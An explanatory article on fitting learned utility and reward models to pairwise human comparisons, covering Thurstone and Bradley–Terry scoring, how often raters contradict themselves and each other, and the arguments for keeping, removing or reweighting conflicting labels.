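# Contradictory human preference judgements in learned utility models: keeping or removing them

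## How a utility model is fitted to comparisons, and what a contradiction is

A learned utility model is a function that gives each option a single number, its score, with higher scores for better options. To fit the model, researchers show people two options at a time, ask which is better, and adjust the scores until the differences between them predict the answers. Each answer is called a comparison. Psychologists used this method in the 1920s to grade handwriting, and food technologists later used it to rank recipes. AI developers now use it to train language models. The options are then usually two replies to the same request, and the utility model is called a reward model.

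Answers conflict when two people prefer different replies, when one person answers differently a few days later, or when a set of answers forms a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scoring can agree with all of these answers, so whoever fits the model has to decide what to do with the ones that do not fit. Researchers give very different advice on this.

### Why comparisons and not scores

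If raters score each reply from 1 to 5 instead of comparing replies, one person may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and a rater's standards can drift during a long session.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparing against scoring in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, 100 people answered one of two versions of the same questions. One version asked for a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the other asked which of two quantities was larger. The researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For city distances, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, while the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. The gap was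 small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), but those figures measure disagreement because there was no right answer. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

This result is slightly odd, since a set of numbers already contains the comparisons and more. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. A comparison carries only one bit of information, so they recommend using comparisons only where the error rate is low enough to make up for that.

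Experts show the same pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, with five specialists for each category of painting. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, rankings built from comparisons reached 0.795 and those built from ratings 0.697. In a smaller experiment with eight raters, reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that comparisons were quicker and agreement was higher. Comparisons can still be unreliable. When Shah and colleagues asked which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes, 40% of the direct comparisons were wrong.

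### From comparisons to scores

The standard method takes inconsistency as its starting point. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. He supposed that each look at an option produces an impression of its quality, and that the impression varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. He defined his scale so that this variation follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The observer picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. When two options lie far apart on the scale, the worse one rarely comes out ahead; when they lie close together, it often does. The share of judgements that go to A therefore measures how far A lies above B. In the simplest version, Case V, the impressions of all options vary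 independently and by the same amount, and the distance is

S(A) − S(B) = √2 · x

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of judgements below it. If the observer picks A 76 times in 100, A lies one unit above B. If the observer picks A 50 times in 100, the two are level. If the observer picks A every time, x is infinite and the method yields no distance at all.

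Thurstone derived the law for one person judging each pair many times. He extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, but warned that assuming a normal distribution is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

Most machine-learning work uses a close relative, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with an earlier version from 1929, for chess. Each option has a positive "worth", and the chance of preferring A to B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two. With the logarithm of the worth as the score s, the formula becomes

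P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. In effect, the Bradley–Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted percentage the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. A score of 3 means that an option is better than one with a score of 2, but not that it is good. Zhao and colleagues met this limit with their paintings and had to reintroduce the ratings to anchor the scale.

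What remains is to find the scores. Developers choose the ones that minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison it is

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's actual answer. Suppose A currently scores 1 point more than B. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the rater picks B, it is 1.31. Training then moves the two scores, and the size of the push equals one minus the probability of the rater's answer: 0.27 for the expected answer, 0.73 for the surprising one. A label that contradicts what the model has learned so far moves the scores more than a label that confirms it. Much of the worry about wrong labels comes from this.

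By the same arithmetic, contradictory answers help determine how far apart two options' utilities are. If A wins three of four comparisons with B, and neither is compared with any other option, the loss is lowest when A's utility exceeds B's by log 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of preferring A. Without the one answer favoring B, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

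L. R. Ford proved the general rule in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it using a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Unique finite scores exist exactly when one can follow arrows from any option to any other. Going from A to B and back requires a loop, so a set of comparisons with no contradiction, and therefore no loop, has no finite best scores. In such cases, Butler and Whelan show in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2004), some of the estimated probabilities go to 0 or 1. Developers can avoid this by penalising large scores or stopping the training early, but then the size of the gap between scores reflects their settings as well as the raters' answers.

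### One comparison, from rater to policy

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined these pieces in a form that language-model developers later adapted. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari game players without writing down what counts as good behaviour. The system cuts two clips, each one or two seconds long, from the behaviour of a policy, the neural network that chooses the robot's actions. It shows the clips to a contractor, who takes about three to five seconds to compare them. The contractor can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that the two cannot be compared.

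The database stores each answer as the two clips and a pair of weights. A clear preference puts all the weight on the preferred clip, and a tie puts half on each. The database excludes answers of "cannot compare".

Under these rules, the loss for a tie is lowest when the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance, and two opposite judgements of one pair affect the fit in the same way as two ties. The fitted model is therefore the same whether a rater saw no difference both times or chose one clip and then the other. The last rule is already a kind of removal, but the rater makes the decision while judging, so nobody has to guess afterwards which answers were doubtful. Bradley describes extensions of the formula that give a tie its own probability, which in one version is highest when the two options are equally good. More recently, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose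 on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

The stored comparison next goes to the reward model, a second neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds the rewards up. Training adjusts this network to lower the cross-entropy loss, on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the policy more likely to take actions that lead to higher predicted reward. The policy's new behaviour supplies new clips, and the loop repeats. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free computer-generated labels. Christiano and colleagues list rater error and inconsistency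 between contractors among the possible reasons human labels did worse.

OpenAI applied the same scheme to language in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The team had about 40 contractors rank sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons. The reward model gives each prompt and reply a single score. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the team shifted the scores so that example replies written by the contractors averaged zero. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

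A rater's slip can affect the finished system because it changes the score of that reply and of other replies that share its features, and the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Many slips in the same direction could matter, though one among tens of thousands of comparisons hardly does.

### Reversals, cycles and disagreements

Three patterns in the data make it impossible for any scoring to agree with every label.

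A reversal occurs when a person prefers A to B in one comparison and B to A in another. To fit both judgements, a utility model would have to score A both higher and lower than B.

A disagreement is a pair of opposite judgements by different people. An ordinary utility model cannot fit both judgements, because it has no input for who is answering. Bradley gives an example from his work with Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven. When the model is fitted to each judge separately, diet 1 ranks last for one and first for the other. Fitting it to all the comparisons together gives the three diets similar scores, which describe neither judge's preferences.

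A cycle is a set of judgements that forms a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can agree with all three, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Cycles can come from one person or from several, and they can occur even when no pair is judged twice. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted such cycles in 1940 to measure how consistent a judge is. A judge who tosses a coin for each answer will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic.

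It is worth working out what the fit does with the smallest cycle, one judgement for each of the three pairs. With a, b and c for the scores, the total loss is

−log σ(a − b) − log σ(b − c) − log σ(c − a)

The three differences always add up to zero. The curve −log σ bends upwards everywhere, so for a fixed sum the total loss is smallest when the three differences are equal, and therefore all zero. The best scores are then a = b = c, which make every predicted probability 50% and the loss 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Scores that agree with two of the three labels have a higher loss. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1, the first two comparisons add 0.31 each to the loss, and the third, whose label has a predicted probability of 12%, adds 2.13, for a total of 2.75. The same answer follows more directly from Bradley's account. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fitted scores depend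 only on how many wins each option has, and here each option has one, so the scores are equal.

Three ties would also have produced three equal scores. The fitted model is therefore the same whether the rater has no preference, made one mistake, or has a preference that really is cyclic (an intransitivity).

Deleting any one of the three labels leaves a consistent order, but the order depends on which label is deleted. Deleting "C over A" gives A, B, C, deleting "A over B" gives B, C, A, and deleting "B over C" gives C, A, B. Each option comes first once and last once. The three labels provide no basis for choosing between these deletions, so any reason has to come from elsewhere, such as other comparisons or knowledge about the rater.

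### One judgement per pair

Unlike the cases discussed so far, most language-model datasets do not compare the same options repeatedly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In a chatbot arena, a public website where visitors vote between the replies of two anonymous systems, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. When the aim is to train a reward model, the options are individual replies, and raters typically compare each reply with one other, once. A set of N replies then comes with about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows like N log N, so each reply cannot be scored from its own comparisons alone.

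The reward model avoids this problem by predicting the score from the text. A neural network turns each reply into a list of numerical features and learns which features predict that a reply will win. What it learns from one pair therefore carries over to others, and it can score replies no rater has seen.

If every reply appears in only one comparison, the data cannot contain a literal reversal, disagreement or cycle, because no pair comes up twice and no loop can close. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected use each reply several times, but a ranking is an order, so the comparisons drawn from it never form a cycle. Because of cost, most of their comparisons had only one labeller. When they measured agreement between labellers, it was only about 73%. A second person judging the same pair would therefore have contradicted roughly one label in four, but the dataset does not record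 these contradictions because most pairs were labelled only once.

Contradictions show up only between similar items. Suppose one rater prefers a short pancake recipe to a long one, and another rater, with a nearly identical request, prefers the long one. If the network's score depends mostly on length, the two labels push it in opposite directions, as they would if the raters had disagreed about the same pair. If the network picks up finer differences between the requests, it can fit both labels, perhaps because the raters had good reasons for their choices and perhaps because it has memorised the examples. Whether the labels contradict each other therefore depends partly on the model fitted to them.

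Anyone looking for contradictions in such a dataset therefore has to infer them, for instance by paying for a second judgement or by checking each label against the predictions of a model trained on the other labels. Either check can be wrong. For example, a label that disagrees with the model's prediction may be a correct judgement of something the model has not learned.

### Five views on what to do

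Some researchers would keep every comparison, arguing that random errors largely cancel out and that the rate of contradiction shows how close two options are. Others would remove the comparisons they judge unreliable before fitting, because wrong labels pull the scores away from what people prefer and a smaller, cleaner dataset may give a better model. A compromise is to keep the doubtful comparisons but give them less weight, because some labels are more doubtful than others. Critics of the single utility scale think the problem may be the model rather than the data, because even with clean labels, one number per option cannot represent people who want different things or a preference that is genuinely cyclic. A final proposal is to show the conflicting answers to the people who gave them and let them resolve the conflict.

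## Why people contradict each other and themselves

Suppose a rater prefers a short pancake recipe to a long one on Monday and the long one on Thursday. The rater may have misread one. The recipes may be about equally good, so something minor could change the choice. The order of the recipes or the wording of the question may have changed. The rater may also have cooked pancakes on Wednesday and found that the short recipe leaves out a step. If the answers came from two different people, they may understand the word "helpful" differently or want different things from a recipe.

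Each of the disputed remedies suits only some of these causes. Removing an answer makes sense if it was a slip. If the recipes are nearly tied, the contradiction is accurate information about them. A rater who changed their mind would want the later answer to count, and two people with different values have not made a mistake. In every case, the dataset contains the same two opposite labels.

### How often people contradict themselves

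The most direct measurement of how often people contradict themselves about chatbot replies is very small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, had people compare two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). This included 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called a reply "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

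With so few judgements, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the actual range is wider because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Since the scale included "about the same", some of the 24 answers that did not match may have been ties rather than reversals.

In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, so each person judged each repeated pair six to ten times. On average, people departed from their own most common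 answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

The researchers excluded 183 of the 1,410 participants for failing attention checks, and most of the rest dropped out before the third session. Those who remained were probably more careful than typical raters and made fewer slips of attention, which makes the 20% on hard pairs more striking.

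People can also contradict themselves within minutes if the question changes form. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots at once, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. Across all pairs of chatbots, excluding ties, the two methods gave the same order about 78% of the time. The same participants had written down two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% said that the old text still reflected their preferences. This contrast suggests that people's general wishes are steadier than their choices between particular replies, although it is easier to agree with one's own text than to reproduce a judgement.

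Careless reading is unlikely to explain all the contradictions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were, and later judged some of the same pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. These figures are not comparable with the ones above because the task is different, but people can evidently judge a pair of texts consistently when they aren't asked which one they prefer.

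Some choices may reflect only a weak preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Participants did not choose again, so the experiment does not measure reversals, but it does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference.

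### From self-agreement to an error rate

How many wrong answers does a self-agreement of 68% imply? Suppose that a rater has a true preference on every pair, gives the wrong answer with the same probability e each time, and errs independently on the two occasions. The answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

The solution is e = 0.2, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04. On these assumptions, one answer in five is wrong. (The equation also has a solution at 0.8, which would mean that the rater is usually wrong.)

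This limits how well any reward model can do when developers test it against such answers. A model that knew the rater's true preference on every pair would match 80% of the labels, and no model could do better except by luck. A model that was right about 90% of the true preferences would match

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74% of the labels. A score in the mid-seventies can therefore belong to a rather good model.

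But the assumption of one common error rate is doubtful. Solving the equation separately for the two groups in the ten-person study gives an e of about 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. The kidney study found a similar spread between easy and hard pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports further evidence from HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset in which several people judged each pair. The test hid one rater's answer and kept the cases where all the others preferred the same reply. The hidden rater agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preference was strong than when it was weak. The difference is small, but NVIDIA had already dropped the pairs with the largest disagreements.

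If error rates vary between pairs, the share of labels a model can match changes too. In the extreme case, the rater tosses a coin on 64% of the pairs and never errs on the rest. Self-agreement is again 68% (all of the 36%, plus half of the 64%), but the best possible model now matches only 68% of the labels, because no model can predict a coin toss. As long as no answer is wrong more than half the time, every other mixture of error rates falls between these two cases, so a self-agreement of 68% puts the limit between 68% and 80%. The coin-toss answers also contain no errors to find, because the rater has no preference on those pairs.

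The estimate of e also depends on the other assumptions. If half of the 24 mismatches in the ten-person study were answers of "about the same", e for the remaining pairs would be about 0.11. Errors are also not independent when the same cause affects both answers. For example, a rater who always picks the longer reply will always repeat their earlier answer, so the equation gives e = 0 however poor the choices are.

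### How often people disagree with each other

Agreement between raters was modest from the start. OpenAI reported about 73% for InstructGPT in 2022. For the comparisons Anthropic released that year, Wu cites 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its raters. Wu's own participants matched Anthropic's labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that their raters agreed with experts in the field about 70% of the time.

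Two other agreement rates from 2026 are about as low as Wu's. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three people judged the same conversations, and any two of them picked the same winner 57.6% of the time on average. One pair agreed only 49.1% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social intelligence, three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of the samples and exactly two agreed on another 52.54%, so two raters picked at random would agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they were guessing. Raters in both projects judged matters on which people can be expected to differ, so these figures do not show that raters have got worse since 2022.

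Mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such figures. If the AttuneBench raters all had the same preferences and disagreed only because of independent errors, each would have to be wrong about 30% of the time.

Some large datasets report much higher agreement after removing conflicting ratings. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. NVIDIA uses a weighted version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for the first round of helpfulness ratings. It rose to 0.706 and then 0.791 as the team excluded raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings. The team discarded about half of all the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000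 pairs, also after keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the pairs on which even those were far apart.

Keeping only the closest answers can produce perfect agreement even among people who have no opinion. If five people answer a two-option question by tossing coins, at least three of them always give the same answer, and those three are the ones kept. NVIDIA's raters had more than two options and surely did better than coin tosses, but the 0.890 figure covers only the answers that were kept, so it is weak evidence of how often people disagree.

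In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined raters' individual answers, including those NVIDIA had left out. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of pairs diverged in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, at least one rater thought the first reply was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

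### What the disagreements are about

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the sources of unreliable labels in 160 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three members of their lab judged each pair again and wrote down their reasons. They could prefer either reply, or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In 25% of the pairs, the majority preferred the reply that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% the majority called both replies bad. From the notes, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability. They then measured how often each occurred among the pairs on which the new raters disagreed, and among those where they agreed that both replies were bad.

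| Source of unreliability | Example | New raters disagreed | Both replies bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what else to do; the chosen reply offers more board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, little context | One reply suggests Legoland, the other shopping and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One reply asks about the user's budget first, the other names a program at once | 29% | 25% |
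| Different thresholds | Two weak replies about meeting people: useless to one rater, while another finds one slightly better | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both | Both replies help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Neither reply understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

The share of mistakes in the whole sample could be much higher than the 2% in the first row. When a label is plainly wrong, the new raters agree with each other and disagree with the original rater, and neither column includes pairs of that kind. The share may still be below 25%, because the new raters were three colleagues from one lab and may have shared criteria that the original rater did not.

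The last two rows describe contradictions that come from the choices raters are given, rather than from their slips or values. Anthropic's raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one of two plans for a burglary, and the dataset recorded the pick as a preference. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding the option, which would turn many arbitrary labels into something like a tie.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their diverging pairs. Length was the most common reason, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases they examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In about a fifth of the cases, the request was ambiguous. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server and the other acted as one. Factual errors and garbled replies played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, often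 because one rater missed an error or minded it less. A case could have several reasons, so the shares overlap.

Both lists probably understate near-ties. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none, and neither team asked the original raters to judge again. When raters disagree about two replies of different lengths, a researcher can always attribute the disagreement to taste in length, even if both raters were choosing almost at random. But equal scores don't prove a near-tie. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), when two replies had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

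Raters may apply different criteria because they interpret the instructions differently or because they value different things. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean quick and another takes it to mean thorough, clearer instructions would settle the disagreement. Clearer instructions will not make them agree if they understand the word the same way but one cares more about speed. Raters may also be picturing different users, a problem known as hidden context.

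### Random and systematic error

Whether an error follows a pattern matters most for fitting. An error is random if its probability does not depend on any feature of the options that the model could learn, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. It is systematic if it depends on a feature of the options, such as length, or on how the question was asked, such as the order of the options. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes the same distinction among a broader list of reasons for disagreement, on the grounds that a model can learn only from systematic variation.

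Suppose 1,000 people compare a good short reply with a worse long one. If a fifth of them click the wrong button, the short reply still gets about 800 votes and the higher score. If 600 of them choose the long reply just because it is longer, the long reply wins, and asking another 10,000 similar people would only make the wrong result more certain.

Asking the same question again tests for random error, so developers can use it to check their raters. Slips and near-ties show up as changed answers, but a bias that acts both times does not. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this method with checking raters against an expert and finds that repetition usually identifies careless raters better, especially when the options are close and a careful rater might reasonably disagree with the expert. The method assumes that careful people rarely change their answers, though the ten-person study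 gives some reason to doubt this.

Repeating a question also picks up changes of mind, which look the same as slips if the person has answered only twice. Three or more answers can help, because someone who errs at random goes back and forth, while someone with a new opinion switches once and stays there. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Purely random errors would not cause this. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

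Repeating a comparison with the replies in reverse order tests whether position affects a rater's choice. A rater who always picks the reply on the left will contradict their earlier answer whenever the order is reversed, but never when it stays the same. Random error can also cause contradictions in reversed repeats, so researchers need repeats in both orders to separate the two effects. The effect of position seems to be small for human raters. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second reply had an advantage of 5.1 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their four chatbots in random order, and the chatbot in the last position still ranked first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

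Rewording the question can likewise reveal effects of wording. If "Which reply is more helpful?" and "Which reply would you rather receive?" produce different winners, the labels depend partly on the phrasing. Rewording will not necessarily reveal that raters interpret "helpful" differently from one another, because each rater can apply their own interpretation with perfect consistency, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Finding those differences requires asking raters what they took the word to mean.

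A bias towards longer replies can pass all three tests, because the replies stay the same however the question is asked. In the PRISM-X study, each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would choose it. Some of this association may reflect a sound preference for replies with more content. To find out how much, researchers would have to vary a reply's length without changing its content.

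## The case for keeping every comparison

The simplest response to contradictory judgements is to fit the model to all of them, and the case for doing so holds even if some of them are wrong. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are both random-utility models, which treat a rater's impression of an option as partly random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in its account of reward models that a larger gap in utility between two options makes the preference more reliable. So if raters keep contradicting themselves about a pair, the gap is probably small. The contradictions help to measure that gap, and deleting them is a bit like throwing out the tails when estimating how biased a coin is.

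### What the minority answers measure

Suppose raters compare A and B ten times and prefer A seven times. If neither option appears in any other comparison, the fitted utility gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, at which the model predicts a 70% chance of preferring A. Deleting the three answers that favoured B makes the record 7 to 0, and the best-fitting gap is then unbounded, as it is for any unanimous pair.

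Deleting the minority judgements makes a pair that split 6 to 4 and a pair that split 9 to 1 both look unanimous. Before the deletion, their fitted utility gaps were 0.41 and 2.20. Afterwards, both gaps depend largely on the training settings.

Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of the gap. The standard error of the 0.85 estimate is about 0.69, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.5 to 2.2, and B might be the better option. The deletion removes all sign of this uncertainty from the record without adding any information about the pair.

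*Resorting Media Ratings* describes a small program whose output shows the problem. The program ranks films, books or other items for a single user by asking which of two the user likes better and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. To ask fewer questions, it also turns the user's old ratings into comparisons between neighbouring items on the list. The item with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie, with half a win for each item.

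In a sample session with 23 anime titles, only one comparison linked the titles rated 9 to those rated 7, and the higher-rated title won it. The fitted scores of the two groups were about 20 points apart, with standard errors of about 18,000. Only one win linked the titles rated 10 to those rated 9, but the user had also declared a tie between a title from each group. That tie, which partly contradicts the old ratings, was enough to keep the fitted scores of all the 9s and 10s within four points of each other.

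### Three options that nearly form a loop

Deleting judgements has wider effects when pairs share options. Suppose raters judge each of three pairs ten times, and prefer A to B by 8 to 2, B to C by 8 to 2, and C to A by 6 to 4. These majorities form a cycle. Someone who wants a consistent ranking might delete the ten A–C judgements because that majority is the narrowest.

With all thirty judgements, A has 12 wins, B has 10 and C has 8. The fitted scores depend only on these totals, so B lies midway between the other two. If g is the gap on each side, the best fit is the one at which A's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

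10σ(g) + 10σ(2g) = 12

The solution is g ≈ 0.27. Without the A–C judgements, the judgements on each remaining pair split 8 to 2, and each gap rises to ln 4, or about 1.39. The order is A, B, C either way, but the model fitted without the A–C judgements implies much stronger preferences.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Predicted from all thirty | Predicted without A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% | 80% |
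| B over C | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% | 94% |

The last row is the strongest argument for keeping the judgements. After the deletion, the model puts the odds that A is preferred to C at 16 to 1, although raters preferred C six times out of ten. On all thirty judgements, the total loss is 20.3 for the full fit and 27.2 for the fit after deletion, which is worse than the 20.8 from giving all three options the same score.

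Those numbers are also a problem for keeping every comparison. The full fit gets none of the three percentages right and is barely better than assigning equal scores. The small gaps between its scores reasonably suggest that no ranking describes these raters well, but a single scale cannot show that a loop in their preferences is the cause.

The size of the gaps between scores matters because training uses it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write A and C. The trained model then writes A about 1.7 times as often as C if the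 scores come from all thirty judgements, and 16 times as often if they come from the reduced data.

Some uses need only the order of the scores. A system that writes several replies and shows the user the highest-scoring one would behave identically under both fits. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) treats correct ordering as the critical property and proposes ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as another way to achieve it. For such uses, the distorted gaps are a weaker objection to removal.

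### The price of random errors

Keeping everything means keeping real mistakes too. Suppose raters click the wrong button in a fraction e of their answers, whatever the options are. If a share p of their intended answers favour A, the share of recorded answers that favour A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, errors pull every split towards 50–50 without pushing it past. At e = 0.2, the rate that the simplest assumptions gave for the ten-person study of ChatGPT replies, a lead of 55 to 45 shrinks to 53 to 47. A is still ahead, but it takes more judgements to see it. Near an even split, the sampling error of a share is about 1/(2√n) for n judgements. If the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, the sampling error has to shrink by the same factor, so the amount of data must grow by

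1 / (1 − 2e)²

At e = 0.2, the multiplier on the number of judgements needed is about 2.8. Putting the 55–45 lead two standard errors from a tie takes about 400 judgements without mistakes and about 1,100 with them. The multiplier is 1.6 at e = 0.1, 6.3 at e = 0.3 and 25 at e = 0.4. It is larger for pairs that are far apart, but about a dozen judgements usually settle those.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same multiplier for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove this for a simplified model with a known error rate. *Resorting Media Ratings* states that the number of comparisons needed to sort a list of N items grows like N log N with or without errors. A higher error rate therefore requires more comparisons but doesn't change how that number grows with the length of the list.

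More data does not correct the fitted gaps, however. With a fifth of the answers wrong, even an option that everyone prefers gets only 80% of the votes, so the fitted gap for a pair can never exceed 1.39, however large the true gap. Errors also make the contradiction rate ambiguous, because careful raters judging a close pair can produce the same split as careless raters judging a clearer one. A 7–3 split, for example, implies a gap of 0.85 if raters make no errors and 1.6 if a fifth of their answers are wrong.

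Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this without deleting anything. They replace the loss for each comparison with

[(1 − e) × loss of the recorded answer − e × loss of the opposite answer] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free data, so the gaps are no longer compressed. In their own label-flipping experiments, it held up better than the ordinary loss. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for raters who answer at random 10% of the time serves the same purpose. Both methods need a figure for the error rate, and if that figure is too high, they will stretch the gaps too far.

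Deleting judgements can work better than keeping them all if the filter is accurate enough. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, 100 judgements of a near-tied pair are about as informative as 36 clean ones. A perfect filter would leave 80 clean ones. An imperfect filter that discards 20 of the 100 breaks even if about seven of the 20 are wrong answers, whereas random deletion would catch four. That standard is not very demanding, so random error alone is not enough reason to keep every comparison.

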